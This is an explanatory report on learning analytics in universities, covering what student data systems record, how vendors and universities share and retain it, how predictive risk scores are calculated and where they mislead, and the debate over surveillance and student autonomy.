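# Surveillance of Students Through University Data Systems and the Loss of Self-Determination

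## What learning analytics is and why universities use it

Learning analytics includes using software to combine a student's records into a single number that estimates how likely the student is to fail a course or leave without a degree. Universities adopted it mainly in the hope of keeping more students enrolled until they graduate. The records can include logins to course websites, assignments, grades and unpaid tuition, as well as details from the application form such as age, ethnicity, home address and school grades. The number is shown to an adviser, the member of staff who helps students choose courses and stay on track, but often not to the student, who may not know that it exists.

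Washington State University built a system close to the one just described. Two administrators there, Kane and Davis (2026), explain in *Ethical Oversight of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* that at the start of the semester the model used each student's application, the financial need that aid had not covered, and census figures for poverty, income and education in the ZIP code of the student's last school. Course registrations, dropped courses and midterm grades were added during the semester. The score changed overnight, and advisers saw it as a dial, with a high reading for a student who might not stay. The first version did not use log-ins to the course website, but the university's analysts are working out how to add them. Staff have argued about whether students should see their own scores. A visible score might start a useful talk about course load or leave the student feeling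 to blame. The University of Montana's guidance for advisers, *Predictive Analytics*, advises them to be mindful of what is on their screens during meetings and not to share the data, but to explain the prediction if a student sees it or asks.

### The basic terms

Most of the data come from two systems. The learning management system, or LMS, is the website on which courses run, such as Canvas, Moodle, Blackboard or Brightspace. Students download readings, hand in work and take quizzes there, and the system automatically creates time-stamped records, called log data, whenever someone uses it. The student information system, or SIS, is the administrative database of enrolment, grades, demographic details and financial aid. A university may write its own software to join the two, as Washington State did, or buy it from a vendor, which often holds the data as well.

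Learning analytics has a narrow and a wide meaning. In 2011 the Society for Learning Analytics Research, the field's scholarly association, defined it as measuring, collecting, analysing and reporting data about learners and their contexts in order to understand and optimise learning. The society revised this definition in 2026 because authors and reviewers for its journal and conference could no longer agree on what belonged in the field. *Reimagining Learning Analytics* (Manly, Divjak and colleagues, 2026) sets out the new wording, which requires that the data yield "theoretically relevant and actionable insights" for learning and teaching. This excludes management dashboards that compare departments or institutions, which usually count as "academic analytics", and contests between predictive models, which belong more naturally to the neighbouring field of educational data mining.

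Universities do not use learning analytics only to support learning. In *Student Privacy in Learning Analytics*, an essay in information ethics, Rubel and Jones include institutional efficiency among its aims, which fits the systems universities run. In the wide sense, then, learning analytics means collecting and analysing data about students to understand or improve their learning, or to manage the institution. Much of the dispute over it concerns its use in managing the institution.

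Predictive analytics uses a statistical model, fitted to the records of past students, to estimate what a current student will do. The output is a risk score, a number or category for the chance that the student will fail a course or leave. When a score crosses a set threshold or a simple rule is met, the system alerts staff or the student. In the version described in *Navigate 360*, a staff guide from the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, each student gets a value between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of returning next term, and the software uses it to sort students into high, moderate and low "support priority". Universities tend to choose gentle names like this. Kane and Davis prefer "student support model" to "student risk model" because they think the word "risk" locates the deficit in the student. Under either name, the calculation is the same and is based on the records of earlier students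 who resembled this one. As the University of Montana reminds its advisers, a student's drive, ambitions and circumstances also affect the outcome, and the model does not fully account for them.

### Why the records must carry names

Universities can find patterns in student data without knowing who the students are. In the early 2010s, six American colleges and college systems pooled more than 3 million course records and 640,000 student records to model which students stay and which leave. They removed the identifying details because the project was experimental. But if the pooled data showed that students who stop logging in during the third week tend to fail, a university could act on this only by finding out which of its current students had stopped logging in. Rubel and Jones observe that data meant to help individual students must therefore keep their unique identifiers, whereas commercial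 and research uses of large data sets can often do without them.

Advisers need students' names so they know whom to call to offer help, but that doesn't mean everyone else at the university needs them. Rubel and Jones give the example of a university that records when students watch online lectures, in order to study whether viewing habits are linked to good marks. That purpose gives the course instructor no reason to see each student's habits, and an instructor who noticed that a student had watched every lecture the day before the test might mark that student more harshly.

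### Where the systems came from

Universities had the data before they had much use for them. They adopted the LMS to run online courses and store teaching materials, and by 2012 more than 6.7 million students in the United States were taking at least one course online. Four products (Canvas, Brightspace, Blackboard and Moodle) have led the North American market for fifteen years, according to On EdTech's *State of Higher Ed LMS Market for US and Canada*, so many institutions came to hold similar records. Niall Sclater, then director of learning and teaching at the Open University in Britain, remarked in *Snooping Professor, Friendly Don?* (2014) that most such records sat in log files that no person or program ever examined.

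Purdue University in Indiana was an early user of learning analytics. Its system, Signals, grew out of research by John Campbell, an administrator in the university's computing centre. Purdue tested it with nearly 2,000 students in the 2006–07 and 2007–08 academic years and announced it more widely in 2009. Signals combined current course marks with data from the LMS to give each student a red, yellow or green light. Students could see this result, unlike at Washington State. SunGard Higher Education, a company, began selling the system nationally in 2010 as Course Signals. Arnold and Pistilli's *Signals at Purdue* reported that it had reached nearly 100 courses and more than 23,000 students by 2012.

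Georgia State University, in Atlanta, applied learning analytics to the whole degree. Its system went live in August 2012, and according to the university's own account, *Advisement GPS* (2014), staff built it from seven years of records containing over 2 million grades. The system used more than 700 different alerts to flag steps that had put earlier students at risk, some of them specific to one major. The university now sends advisers more than 100,000 alerts a year, and other institutions treat the system as the model to copy or criticize.

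Other universities have not all copied Georgia State's choice of data. Timothy Renick, who led the Georgia State project, told the trade publication The EDU Ledger for *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble* (July 2026) that its alerts use majors, credit hours, grades, academic progress and eligibility for financial aid, and leave out race, economic background, ZIP codes and behaviour on campus. Washington State's model used demographic details and ZIP codes from the first day. The two public universities have the same aim but use rather different data, so an argument against one system may not apply to the other.

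### Why universities adopted them

A university's income and reputation both depend on whether its students stay. About one in three American undergraduates who start a bachelor's degree do not finish it within six years, and The EDU Ledger points out that each one who leaves reduces tuition revenue and lowers the published graduation rate. Public funding can add to the pressure to retain students. Tally's *Purdue-developed student intervention tech available nationally*, the university's press release on the sale of Course Signals, quotes a SunGard vice president who said that many states were linking funding to improvements in retention and graduation. He had a product to sell, but the pressure he described has continued.

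Universities also have to give evidence of their performance to legislators, parents and accreditors, the bodies that certify that a college or programme meets a standard. Coppin State University, in Baltimore, used learning analytics alongside other institutional data to show results when its education school sought reaccreditation. Foundations have also funded this work. Rubel and Jones report that about $3 million of the nearly $24 million that the Hewlett and Gates foundations gave to one higher-education programme went to learning analytics.

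Universities also use learning analytics because they are short of staff. An adviser at a large public university may be responsible for 400 or more students and cannot check every record each week to see who has stopped attending. A list that puts the most worrying cases first is therefore attractive.

The people who built the early systems also expressed strong concern for students. Gerry McCartney, Purdue's chief information officer, called the old habit of weeding students out "an incredibly wasteful process for both universities and families". The interests of students and universities usually coincide, since graduation benefits the student and improves the university's figures, but they can conflict. Higher-education researchers met in California in 2016 to discuss the ethics of student data. The resulting paper, Ithaka S+R's *Applications of Student Data in Higher Education*, notes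 that some institutions were using analytics to remove weak students so that recorded retention would look better. A university can use the same prediction that a student will leave either to offer help or to remove the student.

### How common they are

Early-warning systems are now common in American higher education. *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), which the news outlet Inside Higher Ed conducted that spring, reports that 72 per cent of responding college technology officers had early-alert and intervention systems. Some 54 per cent used predictive analytics to identify students at risk, and only 17 per cent made no use of predictive analytics for student success. The difference between the first two figures is probably because alerts do not need a predictive model, since a lecturer can trigger one by reporting three missed classes.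 The percentages are rough because only 130 of the 2,379 invited officers replied, and those with a working system may have been more likely to answer.

A university can have a data system without using it well. In Inside Higher Ed's *2025 Survey of College and University Student Success Administrators* (Flaherty, 2025), 35 per cent of the 204 respondents thought their institution was highly effective at using student data to guide decisions. In the separate survey of technology officers, 69 per cent agreed that their institution used data effectively to support students. The difference in wording explains some of the gap, but technology officers still seem to think better of the systems than student success administrators do.

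### Monitoring, surveillance and autonomy

Monitoring is any systematic recording and review of what students do, whatever its purpose. Surveillance is the monitoring of identifiable people in order to influence, manage or discipline them. A library that counts how many people are in the building at midnight, to decide when to close, is monitoring. A university that lists by name the students who have not logged in this week, so that advisers can contact them, is conducting surveillance, however kind the calls are. Many advisers would dislike the word, but in this sense it does not imply wrongdoing.

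Universities can also use data or a system for a purpose other than the one they introduced it for, which is called function creep. For example, a university might later use a record it made to run a course as evidence against a student.

Students may lose autonomy, or self-determination, which means making decisions for their own reasons and by their own values. Suppose two students open the same optional reading on a Sunday night. One wants to know how the argument ends. The other has no interest in it but knows that the university counts log-ins and does not want an adviser to call. Their log data are identical, but only the first student chose to open the reading for her own reasons. Lawyers use a related term, informational self-determination, for the principle that people should generally decide how data about them are disclosed and used.

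Rubel and Jones add that interfering with someone's autonomy can be wrong even when it does them no harm, just as a doctor may not operate without consent merely because the operation would succeed. They also hold that acting autonomously requires adequate information, a point that defenders of analytics can use. A student who learns in October that she is likely to fail chemistry can make better-informed decisions about the course than one who finds out in December.

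### What the two sides dispute

Supporters argue that learning analytics helps universities notice struggling students who would otherwise be missed. Before Georgia State's system went live, fewer than half of its students graduated, and Renick told WTOP for *Colleges Raise Graduation Rates With New Statistical Tools* (2016) that too many were dropping out "before we were noticing any problems". At the Open University, according to Sclater, a tutor might call a student who had no earlier qualifications and had missed a key assignment, and the call was sometimes enough to get the student working again. The supporters' case does not require new intrusions, since universities already have grades and enrolment records and must keep them. Ignoring signs of trouble in those records is also a choice, and Kane and Davis think it usually leaves help dependent on anecdote and luck.

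Critics reply that students never chose this. Georgia State's student newspaper, in *Your data says a lot about you*, noted that students cannot stop the collection, because the data can be as basic as a B in chemistry. They also cannot easily avoid the learning management system (LMS). At Washington State, 97 per cent of undergraduate course sections use it, so a student who refused to would in practice have to give up the degree. Systems meant to help students can also control them. Rubel and Jones report that in the early 2010s, Arizona State University's advising system told students when they were "off-track" from a plan the software had generated, and blocked them from registering for courses if they did nothing about it.

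Sclater saw two objections to letting students opt out, which otherwise looks like the natural compromise. The students who leave may be the ones who most need the call, and each departure makes the data less useful for everyone else. Both objections assume that the calls help, which is an empirical question. Rubel and Jones ask instead whether benefits of any size would override a student's interest in deciding how the university collects information about her.

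## What university systems record about each student

A student's stake in that dispute depends on what her university holds about her. Few universities publish a full list, but the University of Michigan's *ViziBLUE* website does, under twenty headings that include dining, printing, parking, housing, security cameras and Wi-Fi location as well as academic records. Universities need many of these records to run their services. For example, a network has to identify a phone to carry its traffic, and a library has to keep track of who has its books.

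### Records of study

The learning management system (LMS) produces the most detailed record of a student's work. *Making Sense of Moodle Log Data* (Rotelli and Monreale, 2021) includes some log rows from a Moodle site. Each row lists the time, the user, the page or activity, the action, and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. On one day in January 2021, a user opened a database lesson at 17:33, read another user's message in the same minute, replied at 17:34 and answered a true-or-false question at 17:35. The IP address changed between 17:32 and 17:33, presumably because the user switched connections or the internet provider assigned a new number, so an IP address is not reliable proof of where someone was.

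Canvas, made by Instructure, lets university administrators with the right permission see which pages a named person opened. For each page, it shows the web address, the date, the browser, a figure for "interaction time", and whether the student did something there, such as post a comment or hand in work. Administrators can download up to a year of this activity, for one person at a time, in a file that also includes IP addresses. Instructure's *Statistics* page for developers describes a separate report that lists when a user logged in and out.

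Lecturers see less. A Canvas report shows them how many times each named student opened each course item, with the first and last dates, according to staff guidance from UW-Madison, the University of Wisconsin's main campus. Emory University's *Canvas Data Usage* page says lecturers can see analytics only for their own course, and students can see their own figures in the same tool. On Blackboard, a lecturer can download a student's activity log and pass the file to others. Anthology, Blackboard's former parent company, recommends the log in *Student Activity Log* for looking at students at risk and for settling academic disputes.

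The LMS also stores what students write. The University of Illinois lists discussion posts, assignments, quiz answers, chat messages and conversations with classmates and instructors among the academic data it collects. It tells students only that retention periods vary by system. Blackboard's log goes back 120 days. Canvas shows 365 days of page views, but that figure describes the display, and Emory also builds reports from a separate Canvas data warehouse. Wisconsin keeps teaching records on schedules that state law requires, and UW-Madison's *Teaching and Learning Data Transparency Statement* tells students that in general they may not opt out. The university's reason is that the records support transcripts and letters of recommendation, which students will want later. That is a fair reason to keep an essay or a grade, but a much weaker one for keeping the time at which someone opened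 a page.

### Records of enrolment, reading and movement

The student information system (SIS) holds fewer entries per student than the LMS, but more sensitive ones. The University of Michigan's *Student Record Data* page lists grades, registrations, academic discipline and probation, state residency, eligibility for veterans' benefits and, for students who go abroad, passport and travel-health details. The university shares some of this data with the companies that run its systems, the state's education-data centre and, for international students, the federal system that tracks them.

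University libraries differ in what they record about readers and how long they keep it. The University of Michigan's *Library Data* page states that students can decide whether the library saves their borrowing history, but that it keeps interlibrary loan records indefinitely, and that logs of who used which online journal may include a username and last at least 90 days. Under the University at Albany Libraries' *User Data Policy*, staff keep no borrower information once a book is returned, and do not track for more than one year which digital materials a person has opened. Grand Valley State University's *University Libraries Privacy Policies* state that the server connecting readers to licensed databases logs a random session number instead of a name, and that the university deletes those logs after six months, though a separate audit log does contain usernames. All three libraries lend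 books and license databases, so the differences come from policy more than technical need.

Wi-Fi records show roughly where a student has been. When a phone joins the University of Michigan's network, the university logs the username, the device, the building, floor and room of the access point (the transmitter the phone connects to), and the times of connecting and disconnecting. Because the logged location is that of the access point, a student in the corridor may appear to be in the classroom beside it. The university's *WiFi Location Data* page gives the retention period as 90 days, but another of its pages with the same title gives it as six months, so a student could not be sure which applies.

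Access to these records is more restricted than access to LMS data. Michigan uses aggregated or anonymous Wi-Fi data for planning and does not share a person's location without consent, except for health, safety or legal reasons and under its rules on access to records. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, which has about 4,000 access points, officers responsible for student conduct and academic integrity may send the security team specific questions in writing, according to the university's *WiFi and Network Data* page. The team answers in writing and does not hand over the data.

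Campus card systems similarly record where students swipe their cards. At Colorado Mesa University, an official told The Criterion, the student newspaper, that low Wi-Fi use around some library study rooms might mean the space could be put to better use. The official then described an individual student's card swipes and network activity as a way to help students succeed.

### How one identifier joins the records

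Each of these systems records only part of a student's life, but their entries can be matched. *EPARS* (2020), a study of early signs of academic failure at an Asian university, used one encrypted ID per student to link Blackboard clicks, library entries and grade averages for all 15,503 undergraduates. The encryption hid students' names but did not prevent the linking. In one academic year, the students generated more than 170 million click records (about 11,000 each) and 1.7 million library entries (about 110 each). The library did not record when students left, because they did not need to tap their cards on the way out.

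Michigan's equivalent is the "uniqname", the username that appears in its Wi-Fi, library and AI records. The university includes library data in its analysis of large learning data sets, but its consent rule restricts what it may do with an identifiable person's Wi-Fi location. The shared username makes these records easy to combine, and which ones are combined depends on policy. In practice, many universities could not produce a complete file on one student. Pegah Parsi, chief privacy officer at the University of California, San Diego, has said that "our data really do live all over the place". This disorder gives students some protection against profiling, but it also means that nobody can tell them with confidence who holds which data.

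### How plug-in tools pass data to other companies

An LMS also connects students to other companies' software. A lecturer may add a tool that checks essays for copied text, marks exams or runs students' code. Most such tools connect through a standard called Learning Tools Interoperability, or LTI. When a student clicks the tool's link in Canvas, the LMS sends the tool's server a message that typically identifies the user, the course and the user's role, often with a name and email address. The student then works on that company's server, though the page may still look like Canvas, and her activity there creates a second set of records.

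Sanfilippo and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Governance Not Included*, examined how universities control this traffic. They reviewed public documents from 112 institutions in the United States and Canada and interviewed 25 people who manage data or technology at 14 American research universities. They found that non-profit organisations did most of the checking of plug-ins, that universities did little, and that students and instructors could see hardly any of the process. The checks can also be limited. Moodle asks developers to declare which personal data a plug-in stores or exports, but its guidance lets them judge which fields count as personal data. Moodle then automatically gives a "Privacy Friendly" award to plug-ins that follow the procedure.

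Students who try to trace their data find that responsibility for it is divided between the university and its suppliers. Blackboard receives names, email addresses, student IDs and course enrolments from universities, and may exchange personal information with other tools the university uses. Blackboard's *Privacy Statement* (updated in May 2026) describes the company as a processor that acts on the university's instructions, and refers students to the university's own privacy statement. Illinois tells students that it "strives" to require its suppliers to use their data only on the university's behalf, which is weaker than a promise that every contract does so.

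Contracts would settle some of these questions, but students rarely see them. Professors at Rutgers University in New Jersey used records requests to obtain the university's agreements with ten education-technology vendors. Their article in The Nation, *Platforms Like Canvas Play Fast and Loose With Students' Data*, reported vague terms and unclear end dates for the vendors' use of data. The professors were active in the faculty union and argued for replacing the vendors, so their descriptions of the contracts call for some caution.

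### What one college's contracts contained

The Markup's *He Wanted Privacy. His College Gave Him None* (2023) followed one student, Eric Natividad, through a day at Mt. San Antonio College, a community college east of Los Angeles with more than 26,000 students. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, used public records requests to obtain five of the college's policies and its contracts for the learning management system, exam monitoring and parking system.

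The Canvas contract made Instructure the owner of the usage data but let the company use them only in aggregated or anonymous form, and never for profit or sale. In 2019, Instructure's chief executive told investors that its education data were central to the company's value and could train predictive models. Its privacy officer told The Markup that the company had since stopped work on such models and was not making money from schools' data. The contract with Honorlock, an exam-monitoring company, was looser and allowed it to use, publish and sell aggregate data.

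Exam-monitoring software works through the student's own camera. The college had contracts with Honorlock and Proctorio, whose programs detect whether a face is present and follow eye movements. Both companies say they do not store biometric data or match faces against a database of images. Some competitors match the face on camera with a stored picture of the enrolled student. One student at the college dropped an online course because the professor required Proctorio for every workbook assignment, not only for exams.

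Natividad also had to use a digital textbook from the publisher Cengage, whose privacy policy allowed it to collect the pages he viewed, his keystrokes and his mouse movements, and to share some data for targeted advertising. When he parked, cameras on three patrol vehicles and eleven fixed cameras in the garages read number plates, although under the contract the images were to be stored only if an officer issued a ticket. He had to swipe his card to use the tutoring centres, and staff told him that the college counted the swipes to apply for state grants.

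The most troubling finding came from The Markup's direct analysis of Natividad's network traffic. Outside analytics tools were tracking page views and clicks in Canvas and on the college's website, and sending data to Instructure, Google and Facebook. The tracked pages included one about coping with anxiety and a form on which students brought to the United States illegally as children could request counselling. The traffic is evidence of data that actually left the browser, whereas vendors may not have done everything their contracts allowed.

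### An evening in the log, and as it happened

Machines made all these records as events occurred, so there is reason to trust their accuracy, but they are a much less reliable measure of studying.

| Time | What the log contains | What Ana did |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | Opens the course page | Looked up the week's tasks |
| 19:02 | Downloads chapter 4 | Read the chapter offline until 20:20 |
| 20:20 | Opens the quiz guide | Took a phone call that lasted until 20:48 |
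| 20:48 | Opens the discussion forum | Skimmed it |
| 20:50 | Logs out | Closed her laptop |
| 20:50–21:45 | Nothing | Solved the week's problems with her flatmate, on his laptop and under his log-in |

Ana studied for 133 minutes, 78 reading and 55 solving problems, not counting a few minutes of clicking. The log doesn't record when she stopped paying attention, so an analyst has to estimate time on each page from the gap before the next click. The gaps add up to 110 minutes, including the phone call. Analysts usually discard long gaps, assuming the student has gone away. If they discard gaps over 30 minutes, Ana's total is 32 minutes, 28 of which were the phone call. With a 15-minute limit, her total is four minutes. Canvas's own interaction time counts only periods when the student uses the mouse or keyboard, so it would leave out most of the call, but also the chapter.

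Wisconsin warns its lecturers about both problems, the downloaded reading and the shared log-in. Researchers know about such problems too. *Using Learning Analytics to Study Novice Learners' Work* (2026), a study of beginners solving quantum-computing exercises, joined submissions less than 15 minutes apart into one session. Because that choice affects every time-based measure, the study also tested limits of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and it used the results only to compare exercises and learners. *WeBWorK log files as a rich source of data* (2020) compared students' time in an online homework system with their time in Blackboard. Some students had far less Blackboard time than homework time because they had gone straight to the homework site instead of through Blackboard.

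How an analyst extracts the log can add further errors. Rotelli and Monreale describe a user who opened a course's attendance page at 17:33 and whose next entry in that course came at 18:05. Someone who downloaded only that course's log would conclude that the user had spent half an hour checking attendance. The site-wide log shows the same user on the dashboard and then doing an exercise in a different course. Of the 318,249 entries they collected that were labelled as web activity, 136,446 (43 per cent) came from administrators and automatic tasks such as sending emails.

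Quiz logs are especially easy to misread because they seem to describe behaviour. Canvas records that a student "stopped viewing" the quiz page, which sounds as if the student was looking up answers. University of Pittsburgh's *Managing Assessment Security in Canvas* reports that in testing, 30 seconds without moving the mouse was enough to trigger this entry. A student working out a sum on paper would often leave the mouse still for longer. Chico State's *Interpreting the "Stopped Viewing the Quiz Page" Event in Canvas* says lecturers should never treat the entry on its own as proof of cheating, and the University of Saskatchewan's *Understanding Canvas Quiz Logs* (2025) says the same of quiz logs in general. Canvas's older quiz tool keeps the logs for only six months.

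Errors like Ana's might roughly even out across a large class, but others mostly affect certain students. According to Indiana University's *Use of logs and analytics in grading and conflict resolution*, Canvas did not record page views from smartphones for a few years, so students who relied on their phones seemed not to be attending online. Poorer students are more likely to have only a phone for getting online. Old devices and unstable connections can also corrupt the data.

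Instructure itself advises against using page views for high-stakes analysis of individuals or small groups. It calls the data a "best-effort attempt" suited to totals and averages, and warns that entries may occasionally go missing or appear twice. Yet an adviser who checks one student's log-ins to decide whether to worry is judging an individual. The defence is that an unnecessary phone call does little harm, and that a student who opens nothing for three weeks probably has a problem, however crude the measure. A record can help to predict failure even if it measures study poorly, but staff go wrong when they read it as a description of how hard someone worked.

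### Conversations with AI

Students now ask chatbots many questions they might once have asked a tutor or kept to themselves, and some universities supply the chatbot. Unlike a click log, the resulting record contains the student's own words, including half-formed ideas and mistakes. The University of Michigan's *AI Data* page states that the university collects prompts and uploaded documents, along with the user's name, IP address and role. Microsoft and Google process the material under contracts that forbid them to train commercial models on it. The university's *ITS AI Services Privacy Notice* adds that the service receives student data automatically through the university's single log-in and keeps each user's prompt history between sessions.

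Other universities tell students that nobody reads their chats. The University of Colorado Boulder says on its *ChatGPT Edu* page that staff cannot see individual conversations in ChatGPT Edu, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to universities. The university does collect each user's name, email address, number of messages, rank by number of messages and last active day over a rolling 90-day window, and officials may request specific data through legal processes. Stanislaus State's *What are the privacy and security policies for ChatGPT?* gives a similar assurance on behalf of the California State University system, which collects only basic usage statistics.

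These assurances depend on settings that a university controls. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says that the owner of a university's ChatGPT Edu workspace can grant access to the messages in conversations, including chats that a student has locked with a PIN. OpenAI keeps the compliance logs for 30 days, but a university can download them continuously and apply its own retention policy. Boulder correctly tells its students that staff without permission cannot read their chats, but the university can grant that permission.

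AI tutors inside courses record more, since teachers often want to see how students use them. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) describes a tutor for cybersecurity students that attached the student's open file and terminal, the window for typing commands, to every question. Over a semester the researchers collected conversations on 383 of the 396 assigned challenges. In July 2025 Instructure and OpenAI announced chat assignments for Canvas in which a teacher sees an overview of the student's progress and can open the part of the conversation behind each rating. Canvas can also use AI to summarise students' discussion posts. According to Ohio University's *IgniteAI features in Canvas*, instructors see these summaries but students do not.

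A simpler arrangement lets students decide what to share. One professor quoted in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) had students submit their AI conversations through Canvas and let them remove any part first. He could still see where they got stuck.

*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing instructors a summary of a student's conversation with an AI tutor instead of the transcript. When the session ends, a second AI sorts the student's questions into types, such as planning or fixing errors, briefly describes what she was trying to do, and flags risks such as asking for direct answers. The instructor sees this report under the student's name.

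The researchers tried a prototype on 230 sessions from a 2024 programming class, with the names replaced, and asked six instructors and eight students for their views. Both groups liked it, and the students rated their comfort with the information shared at 4.25 out of 5. But one student did not want instructors to see how many questions students had asked, and another wanted wrong hypotheses to stay private. One instructor asked for an option to inspect the details for at-risk students, who have the most to lose from such inspection.

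A demonstration to eight students cannot show how a class would behave over a term with its own lecturer reading the reports, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether students would ask fewer questions. They also warn that the summaries may be incomplete or wrong. An instructor without the transcript would struggle to notice such errors. The design changes who reads the conversation by default, but the system still stores a filtered copy and sends the session to the second AI.

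## How a student's risk score is calculated

Much of what a university records about a student is not used in her risk score. To calculate the score, analysts choose an outcome to predict, assemble the records of past students, select features (the facts about each student that the model will use), fit a model and set a threshold. EAB, which sells the Navigate advising software, treats its models as trade secrets, but its public *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) describes the model it built for the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee.

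### Choosing the outcome

The Milwaukee model estimated whether a student would return for the next term or graduate before it. EAB's model for South Dakota State University instead estimated whether a student would return the next fall, according to the Student Success Collaborative's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020), published under the name of EAB's product. A student who took the spring off to earn money and came back in the fall would count as a leaver at Milwaukee but not at South Dakota State.

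Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, modelled 32,593 enrolments at the Open University and grouped students who failed with students who withdrew in one "at-risk" category, which made up 53 per cent of enrolments. That category would include a student who withdrew to take a good job. No database records whether leaving was the right decision for the student, so no model can predict whether it was.

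### Past students and their features

EAB fitted the Milwaukee model to degree-seeking students who started between August 2006 and September 2018. Its models for other universities use from two to ten or more years of records, according to Todd Feathers, a reporter who investigated Navigate for The Markup. More years of records give the model more examples, but the oldest come from students who had different teachers, fees and rules.

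The features in the Milwaukee model come from applications, enrolment records and grades. None comes from the LMS, although slides that EAB (2024) made for universities building their own models list LMS data among the first things to collect. EAB fitted separate models for applicants, for students on their first day, and for three later groups divided by credits earned.

The model for applicants has ten features: the type of admission, high school rank, high school grades, the size of the high school, race or ethnicity, gender, and whether the student is transferring, comes from abroad, lives in the state or has a parent with a degree. The student can change none of them by the time the university calculates the score. For applicants and first-day students, EAB lists race as a "High Impact Predictor", meaning that it accounts for more than 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Once students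 have earned credits, the university knows more about them, and race becomes a minor feature while grade average and course load become high-impact ones.

### The formula

EAB promises "the latest breakthroughs in statistics and data science", but the Milwaukee model combines several logistic regressions, a method that statisticians have used for decades. In a logistic regression, the estimated probability that a student will leave is

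$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability. The student's *k* features, written as numbers, are *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, so *x*₁ might be her grade average and *x*₂ the number of courses she has failed. Each feature has a weight, *b*₁ to *b*ₖ. The weight is positive if past students with more of that feature left more often, other features being equal, and negative if they left less often. The constant *b*₀ is the value of the sum in the brackets for a student whose features are all zero, and *e* is a fixed number, about 2.718. The sum can take any value, and the rest of the formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

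Software fits the model by searching for weights that give high probabilities to past students who left and low ones to those who stayed. EAB uses a penalised version, which also keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the old data. For a category such as race, analysts usually create a feature for each group that equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Its weight shifts the sum by the same amount for every member.

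Suppose, with invented weights, that the constant is 1, each point of grade average subtracts 1.2 and each failed course adds 0.7. A student with an average of 3.0 and no failed courses has a sum of −2.6, which gives a 7 per cent chance of leaving. A student with an average of 2.0 and one failed course has a sum of −0.7, which gives a 33 per cent chance. EAB reports the probability of staying instead, so these two students would score 0.93 and 0.67.

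### The threshold and false alarms

A student is flagged when their predicted probability of leaving passes a threshold that someone has set, often based on how many advisers are available. EAB presents its model's performance in these terms, showing how many actual leavers a university would reach if it could contact only the riskiest 5, 10 or 25 per cent of students.

In this example, which uses invented figures, 1,500 of a university's 10,000 students will leave. At the middle threshold, the model flags 60 per cent of those who will leave (900 students) and 20 per cent of those who will stay (1,700 students).

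| Threshold | Leavers flagged | Stayers flagged | Share of flagged students who would have stayed | Leavers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 450 (30%) | 425 (5%) | 49% | 1,050 |
| Middle | 900 (60%) | 1,700 (20%) | 65% | 600 |
| Low | 1,200 (80%) | 3,400 (40%) | 74% | 300 |

At the middle threshold, the model is three times as likely to flag a leaver as a stayer, but stayers outnumber leavers by almost six to one, so about two in three flagged students would have stayed anyway. Lowering the threshold finds 300 more leavers but also flags 1,700 more stayers, which means nearly six unnecessary calls for each extra leaver.

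A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. At the middle threshold the model classifies 7,700 of the 10,000 students correctly, or 77 per cent. A model that flagged nobody would classify 85 per cent correctly without helping any of them.

EAB's figures for Milwaukee imply a better ratio, partly because more students left, with about a quarter not returning. If the university contacted the 25 per cent of students with the lowest scores, it would reach 47 per cent of the leavers, and about half of the students it contacted would have come back anyway. Contacting the same number of students would reach 35 per cent of the leavers if they were ranked by grade average alone, and 25 per cent if they were picked at random.

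The model adds most for students whose grades look fine. Among those with an average above 3.0, contacting the lowest-scoring tenth would reach 34 per cent of those who leave, twice as many as grades alone would find. This is good evidence for using the scores to choose whom to contact. EAB also tells the university that it can confidently use them to assess individuals. That claim is harder to accept, because a student in the lowest-scoring quarter has roughly an even chance of returning.

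### Leakage

Leakage can make a model look far more accurate than it will be in use. It occurs when a feature contains information about the outcome that the university would not have had at the time of the prediction. Suppose analysts want to predict after two weeks who will finish a course, and give the model each past student's total clicks for the whole course. A student who quit in week six has a low total because she quit, so the model is predicting her departure from one of its effects. The university does not yet have that total for a current student in week two.

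Lê and colleagues keep later data out of the score by deleting every record dated after the cut-off from every table before they calculate anything. If analysts add up the clicks first and apply the cut-off later, or join a table that includes later submissions, the score will include data from after the cut-off.

They also measured the effect of leakage using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful student above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One of their models reached 0.715 with only the first week's records and 0.967 when they deliberately included later information. Nearly all of the rise came from later submissions and marks.

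Administrative records also contain less obvious variables that can leak the outcome a model is meant to predict. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) lists several, including the final grade average, a mark showing that the student had "ever dropped" out, and the total number of terms enrolled. The number of terms can leak the outcome because a student with two terms on record is often one who left after two terms. The Milwaukee model uses the number of terms completed, which is a sound feature only if EAB counted the terms up to the date of each prediction. Paz (2025), in *CAPIRE Intervention Lab*, identifies registration for final exams as another possible source of leakage.

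*When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) notes that remedial measures and changes of enrolment status are often consequences of failure, that some impressive results may rest partly on such variables, and that systematic audits for this leakage are rare. A university choosing a product by its advertised accuracy should therefore ask when each variable became available.

### What recent tests of accuracy found

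With leakage removed, Lê and colleagues found that predictions improved as the course went on. The best AUC rose from 0.715 after one week to 0.740 after two, 0.785 after three and 0.860 after eight. In the first week the model relied mainly on the number of clicks, and by the eighth mainly on marks, which the lecturer already has. The log data are therefore most useful at the start of the course, when there is most time to help but the predictions are weakest.

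The choice of formula affected accuracy less than how far into the course the prediction was made. After eight weeks, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820, and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, had an AUC of 0.860. Both would probably do a little worse in practice. Lê and colleagues tested their models on randomly chosen students from the same courses as the students used for fitting, whereas a university has to use data on past students to predict outcomes for new ones. They also had to assume that marks became visible on the day a student submitted the work, because the data set does not record when lecturers released them.

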